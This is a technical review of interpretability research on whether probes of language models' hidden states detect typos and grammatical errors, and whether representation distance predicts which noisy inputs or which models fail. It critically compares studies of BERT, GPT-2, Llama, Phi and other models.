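*Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* used a stricter test, in which linear probes labeled every word in a sentence as right or wrong. It covered only subject-verb agreement. The training sentences came from learner essays, while the test sentences, such as "The farmer near the parents smile," came from templates. The measure was F1, which is high only when a probe finds most of the wrong verbs and rarely flags a correct one. A probe that flags every verb would score 0.43.

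ELECTRA scored highest, at 0.95, which is unsurprising because it was pretrained to spot replaced words. BERT scored 0.89, RoBERTa 0.80 and GPT-2 0.45, each at its best layer. BERT was well ahead of RoBERTa here, whereas RoBERTa led by 0.4 points in Yin and colleagues' test of the same kind of error. When the training sentences came from Wikipedia edits instead of essays, BERT fell to 0.73 and RoBERTa to 0.70.

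The two experiments differ in several ways. Yin and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text, asked for one verdict per sentence, and used a probe that could combine information from every word. A ranking of models that depends on choices like these is a weak basis for predicting which model will cope best with noisy text. The agreement study included no noisy tasks, so it can't show which ranking predicts this better.

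### Newer models, and the problem of size

Two studies from 2026 show that decoder-only models separate correct from incorrect sentences internally, although GPT-2 scored near the baseline.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 decoder-only models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including GPT-2. They used about the simplest probe possible. It averages the hidden states of grammatical sentences ($\mu_1$) and of ungrammatical ones ($\mu_0$), and takes the difference:

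$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The probe centers the hidden states, then labels a sentence grammatical if $\theta \cdot h$ is positive. A probe this simple can learn very little grammar by itself, but it works only if errors shift hidden states in a consistent direction.

Li and Kim trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs that each target one grammatical contrast. A probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a clear margin. The success rate ranged from 13% of sets for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, to 94% for Qwen3-14B. Probes succeeded on at least 27 sets for every model except Pythia-14M.

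In a second experiment, they fitted probes at the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, at the word just before it, and at the end of the sentence. The probes detected a signal in all 25 models at the ungrammatical word and at the end of the sentence. They detected none at the word before the error, as expected. The number of parameters explained 51.5% of the variation between models in probe success at the ungrammatical word and 59.0% at the end of the sentence.

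To test whether the probe only measures how improbable the model finds a sentence, Li and Kim fitted it to grammatical sentences with low probability and ungrammatical ones with high probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. However, the signal isn't purely grammatical. Probes fitted to grammar sometimes also separated sentences by properties such as plausibility or truth, with a success rate of 11%, compared with 56% for grammar.

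Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on sentences that a program had corrupted. The program took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and, in each one, inserted up to five random tokens, deleted up to five, or shuffled five neighbouring ones. This damages a sentence much more than a typo does. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?", from which no reader could recover the question.

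The probes nevertheless worked on grammar benchmarks written by people. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' probabilities did. A probe trained only on English hidden states from Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for probability. The probes were worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that they respond mainly to grammar. Probes that used only 0.01% of the numbers in the hidden states, roughly ten, still worked well.

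Li and Kim ask whether grammaticality is readable from hidden states, how distinct it is from related properties, and how widely it generalizes. Wang and colleagues compare their probes with string probability. Neither of these 2026 studies tests robustness, so a model could score highest in both and still lose much of its accuracy when someone misspells a mathematics problem.

Comparing these scores with published robustness results would be a risky way to fill that gap, because of the effect of model size. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into 1 to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly, and the larger models kept more of their accuracy. If larger models make errors more detectable and cope with them better, the two measures will correlate across models even when neither affects the other. A useful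 test would have to compare models of similar size or check whether detectability still predicts robustness after controlling for size.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports both measurements for four modern models. Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and the typos drop, repeat, replace or reorder letters within a block. The researchers trained a linear probe on three kinds of typo and tested it on the fourth, using different questions. They also measured the models' accuracy on 35,030 four-choice exam questions. The table averages the results over the four kinds of typo.

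| Model | Typo detection (AUROC) | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A.X-3.1-Light | 0.943 | 2.9 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 0.937 | 3.8 |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 0.924 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.905 | 3.3 |

The rank correlation between detectability and robustness in this table is zero. Dividing each loss by the model's clean accuracy raises it to 0.4, so these four models provide little evidence about whether the two are related. The larger EXAONE model lost more accuracy than the smaller one.

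The same paper tests whether typos change the hidden states in the same way that wrong answers do. The researchers computed one direction from clean questions the model got right to clean questions it got wrong, and another from the clean questions it got right to misspelled ones. In a plot of the hidden states along these directions, misspelled questions had moved in the typo direction whether or not the model still answered them correctly. A probe trained to find typos will therefore flag many inputs that the model answers correctly.

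### How much task information survives

Whether hidden states still contain the information a task needs is a separate question from whether they reveal errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this for one kind of information, the difference between true and false statements, using ten decoder-only models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions and statements.

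They used three methods to measure how well the model separated true statements from false ones. The first two were a linear probe and a small neural network, each applied to the hidden state at the last token of a statement. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was true and compared the output probabilities of the two answers. They scored each method by its AUROC.

Haller and colleagues then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, the inverted word order of the film character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score cannot be explained simply by an old probe failing on unfamiliar text. They compared the alterations by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would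 be 20.

Separation fell as perplexity rose. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The steeper slope for P(True) suggests that the model's own answers degraded more than a newly trained probe did, so some information that survived in the hidden states may not have reached the output.

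Typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered separation roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation, however, lowered separation sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Negation changed neither. Separation held up well in marketing and sociology but fell steeply in world history.

The result most relevant to robustness comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. True and false were easier to separate in this subset to begin with, but separability declined about as fast as in the full set.

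| Method | Slope, all questions | Slope, questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network probe | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| P(True) | −0.59 | −0.67 |

They conclude that a correct answer on a benchmark does not imply a more stable internal representation. That seems right, but the model gave those correct answers to clean questions. The comparison does not include its answers to the same questions with typos added, so it cannot show whether the questions with the largest loss of separation were the ones whose answers flipped. Even with those answers, it could not show this for single questions, because each AUROC describes a whole set of statements.

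Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardized, but they report −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, and a fully standardized slope with a single predictor cannot be below −1. They also give two different slopes for the neural-network probe on MMLU with the same model, −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, and don't explain the difference. It is therefore safer to compare slopes within one analysis than across analyses.

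The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline in AUROC of all ten models, and Gemma-3-4B had the shallowest, at −0.07. At face value, this is the reverse of the finding that larger models keep more accuracy under typos. This pattern may partly be an artefact of measuring the decline against perplexity. Text usually has lower perplexity under a larger model, so the same fall in AUROC could cover a shorter range of perplexity and look steeper. With P(True), larger Llama models were slightly more robust.

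A fixed probe can do much worse than a newly trained one. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty" direction to models' hidden states on original questions, where it separated the two classes almost perfectly. On paraphrased questions, the same direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Paraphrases differ from typos, but a deployed model's readout is also fixed, so Haller and colleagues' newly trained probes may overestimate how much of the surviving information a model can use.

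### What a probe cannot show

One reason a model may not use what a probe finds is that hidden states can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has a small example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, each half the time, and let the final hidden state contain it exactly. Suppose the model computes these scores:

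$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_1 = Z - 2$$

The score for answer 1 is either −2 or −1, so the model always outputs answer 0 and is right half the time. A probe on the same hidden state is right every time.

Real models can come close to this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected cases in which a model had chosen the wrong one of about 50 candidates and trained a linear probe on its final hidden states. The probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time. The inputs were not noisy, but models could fail on noisy inputs in the same way. If so, a probe for task information would detect the right answer even though the model gave the user a wrong one.

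A comparison across models found a similar result. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words from the hidden states of 32 models, then checked whether models with better probe scores were also better at giving the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair a higher probability. Scores from the best-known type of probe explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP performance between models, which was not statistically significant, and scores from another type explained none.

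The correlation was significant in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word meaning instead of syntax could also correlate strongly with a single grammar task. For the hardest sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe found the grammatical link that should determine the right answer, such as the link from a subject to its verb, and whether the model preferred the right sentence. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40 to 60% of the time.

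This evidence is indirect because the probes measured sentence structure in correct sentences, not error detectability. But what they measured is much more closely related to choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair than to solving a misspelled mathematics problem. If probe scores fail to predict performance on the first task, a strong link to performance on the second would be surprising.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes probes that did not train reliably and warns against concluding from their failure that the information was absent, since a different probe might have found it. Similarly, Haller and colleagues' falling scores show that true and false became harder to separate with the probes they used, but not that noise had erased the difference.

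Trained networks can also represent a feature that a probe can detect but that shifts the representation very little. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a probe could read phonetic information from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing when the researchers tried to reconstruct those layers from a set of known features. Errors in text may also be detectable while having little effect on the overall representation.

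The hardest problem for this evidence is that a probe may detect an error whether or not the model can recover the intended text. Suppose two models read "What does a baromter measure?" In one, the later layers restore the representation of "barometer" but also retain a sign that the spelling was odd, perhaps because that sign helped trigger the correction. In the other, the fragments of the word produce hidden states unlike any from training, and the model never recovers the intended word. A probe could detect the typo equally well in both, but only the first model is likely to answer the question.

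Low detectability is just as ambiguous. A model might correct the typo so completely that no trace remains by the last layer. Or it might treat "their" as the intended word when the writer meant "there", and misread the sentence without any internal sign of an error. Telling these cases apart requires a second probe for the intended word, at the same layer and on the same inputs, together with the model's answers. If the probe can recover the intended word and the answer is still wrong, the error disrupted either processing after that layer or information that the probe did not cover.

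## Predicting which inputs will fail within one model

Someone who has already chosen a model may want to know which misspelled questions it is likely to get wrong. Questions with the largest representation distance, meaning those that move the hidden states furthest, fail more often than the rest. But the difference is small, and other properties of the questions may explain part of it.

### Failing inputs move slightly further

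Labiosa and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters (Phi-3.5, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). The six kinds of noise were typos, character confusions typical of scanned text, spacing errors, swapped letter case, speech-like substitutions and homophones. Most tests used 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The noise was fairly heavy, with typos changing 5% of characters, enough to put an error in nearly a quarter of five-letter words.

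They also measured distance on the exam questions of MMLU and the reasoning tasks of BBH. In Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the two models they checked, distance rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way on all three benchmarks (correlations above 0.95). That makes the average pattern a property of the model, so it cannot tell one input from another. For that, they compared the sentence-level distances of failing and surviving inputs at each layer, using a standardized gap known as Cohen's d:

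$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{mean distance of failing inputs} - \text{mean distance of surviving inputs}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

In Phi-3.5 the gap was negligible in the early layers, appeared between layers 20 and 27, and peaked in the last few layers at 0.4 to 0.6 for most kinds of noise and about 0.9 for homophones. Homophones may stand out because a swap such as "four" for "for" can put a new number into a mathematics problem. The other four models also had their largest gaps in deep layers.

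If both sets of distances follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.5 means that the curves share about 80% of their area. Suppose that 20 of 100 noisy questions fail, and someone flags every question whose distance is above the average for failing questions. This catches 10 of the 20 failures but also flags about 25 of the 80 questions that don't fail. Of the flagged questions, 29% fail, compared with 20% overall. Catching 18 failures would mean flagging about 63 of the 80 that don't fail. With the homophone gap of 0.9, the AUROC would be about 0.74, which is more useful but still leaves many errors.

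Labiosa and colleagues conclude that measuring distance at only one layer loses information, and that final-layer distance alone predicts failure weakly. In Llama-3.2-1B, final-layer distances differed significantly between right and wrong answers for only four of the six kinds of noise, and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. If half of the smaller model's 500 answers were wrong, a significance test would detect a gap of 0.3 about nine times in ten, so the gaps for the other two kinds are probably small. In Phi-3.5, the final layer is among those with the largest gaps, so choosing a different layer would not help much for that model. Combining several layers might help, but they do not report testing this.

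Even if the gap were larger, the distance would be hard to use in practice. Computing it requires the clean input, and someone who has the clean input could simply give it to the model.

### Whether the change grows from layer to layer

An input's effect might be easier to predict from how the change develops across layers than from its size at one layer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested this in *Fragile Reasoning* with 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". These rewordings contain no spelling or grammatical errors, so the results may not carry over to noisy input.

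They applied each model's final readout to the hidden states at every layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. At each layer $\ell$ they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\Delta_\ell$ between the original and the reworded problem. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of steps between layers at which this divergence grows:

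$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L - \ell_0} \sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_{\ell+1} > \Delta_\ell]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $\ell_0$ is the first layer at which the most probable token differs between the two versions, and the bracket is 1 if the divergence grew and 0 otherwise. Suppose the versions first differ at layer 4 of 8, and the divergences from there on are 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. The divergence grows in three of the four steps, so the index is 0.75. A second rewording with divergences of 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.022 and 0.023 barely changes the probabilities, but its index is also 0.75 because the index ignores the size of each change.

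Flipped pairs had a slightly higher average index than the others in all three models: 0.616 against 0.545 in Mistral-7B, 0.548 against 0.511 in Llama-3-8B, and 0.500 against 0.472 in Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the flip rates and the AUROC of three ways to predict a flip.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, changed names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
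| Flips, changed number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| AUROC, amplification index | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| AUROC, first layer that differs | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| AUROC, type of rewording alone | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The last row gives the AUROC, calculated from the flip rates, of a rule that predicts a flip whenever a number format changed. In Mistral-7B, 70% of the flips came from changed number formats, and 67% of the other pairs had changed names. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two shares, or 0.68. The type of rewording alone would therefore have predicted flips about as well as the index in Mistral-7B, and better in the other two models. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" also alters the tokens differently from changing a name, which could affect the index whether or not the answer flips. Showing that the index adds anything would require computing its AUROC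 separately for each type.

The effect sizes that Han and colleagues report for the first layer that differs would imply AUROCs of 0.73 for Llama-3-8B and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B if converted in the same way as their other results. Their p-values fit the lower figures in the table better, but the discrepancy makes it uncertain which predictor did better in Llama-3-8B. The flip rates are also surprisingly high. Llama-3-8B kept almost nine in ten of its correct answers under typos in Labiosa and colleagues' tests, but a change of number format flipped 43.8% of all its answers in Han and colleagues' tests. If the rewording sometimes changed how the model formatted its answer, and the scoring counted that as a mistake, some of these flips are not failures of reasoning.

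In Mistral-7B, the average divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. These measurements come from the answer token, where the divergence at the last layer compares the model's two outputs. A large value there mostly reflects that the answer changed, so divergence may not be the much stronger signal than the index that it appears to be.

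### Spotting the noise and spotting the wrong answer

A probe can work without a clean input. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) trained one to predict whether an answer is correct, mainly in the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in its positions over several steps, usually the most certain ones first. Each position can use information from the text on both sides of it.

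LLaDA's confidence in its answers was a poor guide to their accuracy when the input was noisy. Yadav and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens when it filled them in. When they swapped letters in GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982.

Their readout is a linear probe on the average of the answer tokens' hidden states at one layer. They fitted it on 200 prompts whose answers they had marked right or wrong, then tested it on 400 others. The probe therefore estimates whether the finished answer is right, and does not measure representation distance or error detectability.

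In the test closest to ordinary typing, a program inserted common human misspellings from a Wikipedia list, changing about 16% of words but no numbers. The model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.781 for the readout. With swapped letters, the readout raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.665. Comparing the two gains is risky because the experiments probably differed in more than the noise. Accuracy was 76.5% with the human misspellings, but the main test reported only 56.0% on clean prompts.

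Yadav and colleagues also used LLaDA's hidden states to build an error detector, which separated clean from noisy prompts with an AUROC of 0.986. The detector allows a rare direct test of whether error detectability predicts failure within one model. The table compares the detector with other ways to rank the 400 answers to problems with swapped letters. The probes here were trained on both clean and noisy examples, which is why the readout scores 0.720 instead of 0.665.

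| Score used to rank answers | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.535 |
| Error detector | 0.548 |
| Model's own confidence | 0.575 |
| Probe on the prompt alone | 0.647 |
| Probe on the answer (the readout) | 0.720 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 0.711 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | 0.842 |

The error detector was nearly perfect at detecting errors but close to useless for ranking answers, partly because every prompt in this test was noisy, so there was little for it to separate. If half the prompts were clean and half noisy, with the accuracies above, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.59 for correctness, because the model answers many clean prompts wrongly and many noisy ones correctly. This agrees with the Korean study, in which misspelled questions moved in the typo direction whether or not the model answered them correctly.

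The approach also works on decoder-only models. In Llama-3-8B, the readout raised the AUROC under noise from 0.628 to 0.721 but made no significant difference on clean prompts. Agreement among ten extra answers was far more informative than the readout, so it is the better option when generating them is practical.

Swapping letters can also scramble digits, which changes the problem and may make the recorded answer wrong. Scrambled digits do not explain the readout's advantage over confidence, because that advantage was larger (0.732 against 0.550) on the 46% of prompts whose numbers were unchanged.

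### What else could explain the predictions

All these measurements may partly reflect how hard the question is, since a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer with or without typos. LLaDA answered 44% of the clean prompts incorrectly, so predicting which noisy prompts fail largely means predicting which questions are hard. Labiosa and colleagues do not say whether their failing group excludes problems that the model also got wrong on clean text, which were about 15% of all problems for Phi-3.5.

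In the table above, the probe on the prompt alone gives one estimate of how much difficulty matters. It had no access to an answer, but its AUROC of 0.647 is halfway between those of the model's confidence and the full readout. The answer's hidden states added 0.073 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.115). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, while prompt length and the number of proof steps in the problem reached 0.686 without it. On a second set of questions, hidden states added only about 0.05 to a baseline that included such features.

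Another simple predictor is a model's margin on the clean input, meaning the difference in probability between its top two answers. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions or added keyboard typos, and tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into four groups by margin. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the highest flip rate, which is consistent with the margin argument. Measuring the margin doesn't require hidden states, so representation distance is worth measuring only if it improves on predictions made from the margin alone.

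*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured something similar in image classifiers, namely how far small changes to an image moved the output scores. It added this displacement and a measure of decision consistency to a model that already used the margin, which raised the AUROC for correctness by only 0.003, averaged over 84 trained classifiers. The displacement was about the same for images the classifiers got right and wrong. Text models may differ. Labiosa and colleagues found that in Phi-3.5, inputs that failed moved further than inputs that did not, but they report no comparison with the margin. Liu and Chu compared their gradient-based bound with prompt sensitivity across models, not across inputs.

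Prompt length can hide a real relationship between sensitivity and failure, as well as create a false one. Suppose noise alters one token in ten, and each altered token's representation moves in an unrelated direction. Doubling the prompt's length then roughly halves the sentence-level cosine distance, because more movements cancel in the average. Longer mathematics problems also tend to be harder, so the model could fail on them often even though their average distance is small. The difference in distance between failing and surviving inputs would then look smaller than it is among problems of equal length.

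The severity of the noise probably has the opposite effect. At a rate of 5%, a question of 200 characters gets 10 errors on average, but by chance some get 4 and others 16. More errors probably move the hidden states further, and they also do more harm. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered syllables rose from 5 to 25%, by up to 10 points in the larger EXAONE model. Distance might then predict failure only because it rises with the number of typos, which a spell checker could count. To deal with severity, Yu and colleagues made a lightly and a heavily corrupted version of each question, and the heavy version contained every error in the light one. In the group with the smallest margins, flips were more frequent under the heavier noise, and difficulty could not explain the increase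 because the questions were the same.

Predictions also need testing on unseen data. Labiosa and colleagues used the same inputs to find the layers with the largest gaps and to measure those gaps, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. This is less of a concern for Han and colleagues' index because it has no fitted parameters. Yadav and colleagues did use separate test prompts. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, their readout beat the model's confidence by 0.081 in cross-validation on the training prompts but was worse by 0.070 on the test prompts. It helped on five of eleven benchmarks. Even on GSM8K, where the average gain over four random draws of the noise was 0.073, one draw gave a loss of 0.037.

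A readout fitted once on GSM8K still worked when the noise rate changed or when keyboard typos replaced swapped letters. It did not transfer to ARC-Challenge's science questions, where the gain was an insignificant 0.021 until a new readout was fitted on that benchmark. Anyone using such a readout would therefore need marked answers for each new task.

A better-controlled test of representation distance would use many noisy versions of each question, all with the same number of errors, and check whether the model fails more often on the versions that move its hidden states further. The question's difficulty, clean margin and original length would be the same for every version, so they could not explain the result.

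## Comparing models and kinds of noise

The inputs a model fails on have slightly larger representation distances than its other inputs. Choosing between models requires comparing distances across models, and deciding which kinds of error to clean up before text reaches a model requires comparing them across kinds of noise. So far, representation distance has ranked kinds of noise by harm fairly well within one model, but it has been a poor guide to which models cope best with noise.

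### Steadier models are not always more robust

The table breaks down the comparison of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B by Labiosa and colleagues, with the final-layer, sentence-level distance for each kind of typo.

| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, inserted characters | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| Distance, swapped characters | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| Distance, neighbouring keys | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Correct answers that survived | 60–72% | 87–90% |

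Llama's distances were more than four times as large, but Phi lost two to four times as large a share of its correct answers.

Each model was tested on its own set of 200 problems that it had solved in clean form. Phi's set probably includes harder problems, because its clean accuracy was higher (85.4% against Llama's 78.4%). Multiplying each model's survival rate (the share of its 200 problems that it still solved with typos) by its clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison. By that estimate, Llama solves 68 to 71% of all problems both with and without typos, and Phi solves 51 to 61%, so harder problems don't explain Phi's lower survival rate.

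The distances are harder to compare across models than the answers, because hidden states are closer together in some models than in others. Relative to the usual distance between unrelated texts, a change of 0.02 in Phi may be as large as one of 0.08 in Llama. Still, someone choosing between the two models would have used the raw distance, and would have picked the less robust one.

The two models also differ in how the change develops across layers. Phi removes much of the initial distance by its final layer, while in Llama, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B the distance tends to grow with depth. Labiosa and colleagues call Phi's pattern "spike-and-suppress" and Llama's "late accumulation". Gemma-2-9B follows Phi's pattern, removing 21 to 51% of the initial distance depending on the kind of noise. Homophones are a partial exception to late accumulation, since Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 all removed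 35 to 40% of the initial distance for them.

Phi absorbed the change early but did worse, contrary to what one might expect. This compares only one model of each type, and the two also differ in size, training data and much else. Late accumulation gets stronger in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average distance in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5 this ratio rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion, and in Llama from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion. Size could therefore explain a correlation between robustness and the growth of distance with depth, just as it could explain one between robustness and detectability.

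Other internal measurements have not ranked models much better. Chan and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring hidden states vary. Replacing 30% of tokens at random changed intrinsic dimension more in four GPT-2 models than in two small Qwen2.5 models, but GPT-2's loss (its average negative log-likelihood per token) rose by 0.86 less. With random words, GPT-2's intrinsic dimension again changed more, while its loss rose by 0.14 less. With shuffled tokens, GPT-2's intrinsic dimension changed more and its loss also rose more, by 0.30. The two families split text into different tokens, so their losses are not strictly comparable. Tao and colleagues measured how evenly hidden states in the models' middle layers spread over the available directions. This evenness varied widely between model families but did not track how stable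 their outputs were under noise.

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, an older study, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) concluded that GPT-2 has more robust representations than BERT and T5. This is not evidence on the other side, because their robustness score is the task score on altered text divided by the task score on clean text. They used CKA to compare each model before and after fine-tuning, not to compare clean with noisy input.

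GPT-2's lead is also partly due to its low starting accuracy. When Neerudu and colleagues changed 10% of characters in a paraphrase task, GPT-2 kept 97% of its clean score, T5 65% and BERT 43%. But GPT-2 started at 72% accuracy, compared with 86% for T5 and 83% for BERT. On a two-way inference task, GPT-2 kept 99% of its clean score, but that score was only 57%, which is close to guessing and left little room to fall. Some low scores aren't failures, because one of the tasks asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and deleting the sentence's verb may change the right answer.

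### Ranking kinds of noise by harm

Chan and colleagues also compared six kinds of noise on the smallest GPT-2. They measured how much the generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss, which was 3.92 on clean text.

| Noise | Text change, 5% rate | Loss, 5% rate | Text change, 30% rate | Loss, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 6.10 | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 5.91 | 0.80 | 7.19 |
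| Random tokens | 0.18 | 4.81 | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 4.67 | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 4.21 | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 4.37 | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The earlier example of the two measures disagreeing came from the 30% noise rate, where their rank correlation is 0.49. At 5%, which is closer to real typing, the correlation is 0.89, and random characters and keyboard typos rank highest on both measures. The measures therefore disagree mainly when text is heavily corrupted. Loss also becomes an odd measure of harm at high rates. For random characters, it fell from 7.21 at 30% to 6.73 at 50%, probably because the text had broken up into short fragments, which are easier to guess than whole words.

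CKA between clean and noisy hidden states was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos and stayed relatively high for shuffled tokens, so it follows the change in the generated text more closely than the loss at the 30% rate. But part of this pattern probably comes from the misaligned tokens described earlier, which affect CKA most for the kinds of noise that split the most words.

Two comparisons avoid this problem because they keep the number of tokens fixed. Shuffling tokens left CKA higher than replacing them at random did, and it also did less harm on both measures. Chan and colleagues also used a method called HotFlip to choose replacement tokens that would do as much damage as possible. Compared with random tokens in the same positions, these lowered CKA further, raised the loss from 8.52 to 11.03 and increased the text change from 0.57 to 0.64. In both comparisons, lower CKA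 went with more harm, but neither involves anything like ordinary typing.

The same noise rate also affects more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. Changing 30% of characters at random alters about 83% of five-letter words, while replacing 30% of words alters only 30%. This difference accounts for some of the apparent severity of character noise.

### What a typo does to the tokens

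Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until common words become single tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is one token. If someone types "asssembly", the extra letter disrupts the merges, and the tokenizer may produce "ass" and "sembly". The model then looks up two vectors that it learned separately from the one for "assembly", and every later word moves back one position.

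The token "sembly" is left over from building the tokenizer's vocabulary, where it was a step towards longer tokens. It rarely appears in clean text, so the model has had little training on it. Removing such tokens reduced the accuracy lost to misspellings from 1.78% to 0.82% in Qwen3-8B and from 0.98% to 0.29% in Qwen3-32B.

Tokenizers can also split correctly spelled words awkwardly. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), Phi-3.5's tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". The effect of a typo therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the word when it is spelled correctly.

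Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, grouped misspelled words by what happened to their original tokens. "Taaasty" loses the single token "tasty", and "stunn" loses both tokens of "stun" ("s" and "tun"). "Efeectiveness" loses "effect" but keeps "iveness", while "insuubstantial" keeps every original token and gains an extra "u". For each group, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and misspelled words, and how often a classifier still correctly labeled the word positive or negative, counting only words it got right when correctly spelled. The table converts these similarities to word-level representation distances.

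| Original tokens | BERT: distance | BERT: survived | RoBERTa: distance | RoBERTa: survived | ALBERT: distance | ALBERT: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only token lost | 0.71 | 56% | 0.46 | 66% | 0.59 | 61% |
| Several, all lost | 0.59 | 65% | 0.34 | 60% | 0.53 | 63% |
| Some lost | 0.42 | 80% | 0.24 | 75% | 0.38 | 76% |
| All kept, others added | 0.31 | 91% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.26 | 93% |

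Within each model, the kinds of noise that move a word's representation further also do more harm, except for the order of the first two rows in RoBERTa. This is the best evidence that representation distance can rank kinds of noise, though it comes from four groups of single words without context.

The same distances do not predict which model copes best with noise. RoBERTa has the smallest distance in every row, but in the second and third rows it keeps fewer correct answers than either of the other models. Li and colleagues warn against comparing their similarity scores between models because some models crowd words closer together than others. As a reference point, they measured how close each word was to the unrelated word "the". In BERT, the mildest damage moved a word about as far from its clean version as "the" is, but the classifier still got 91% of those words right.

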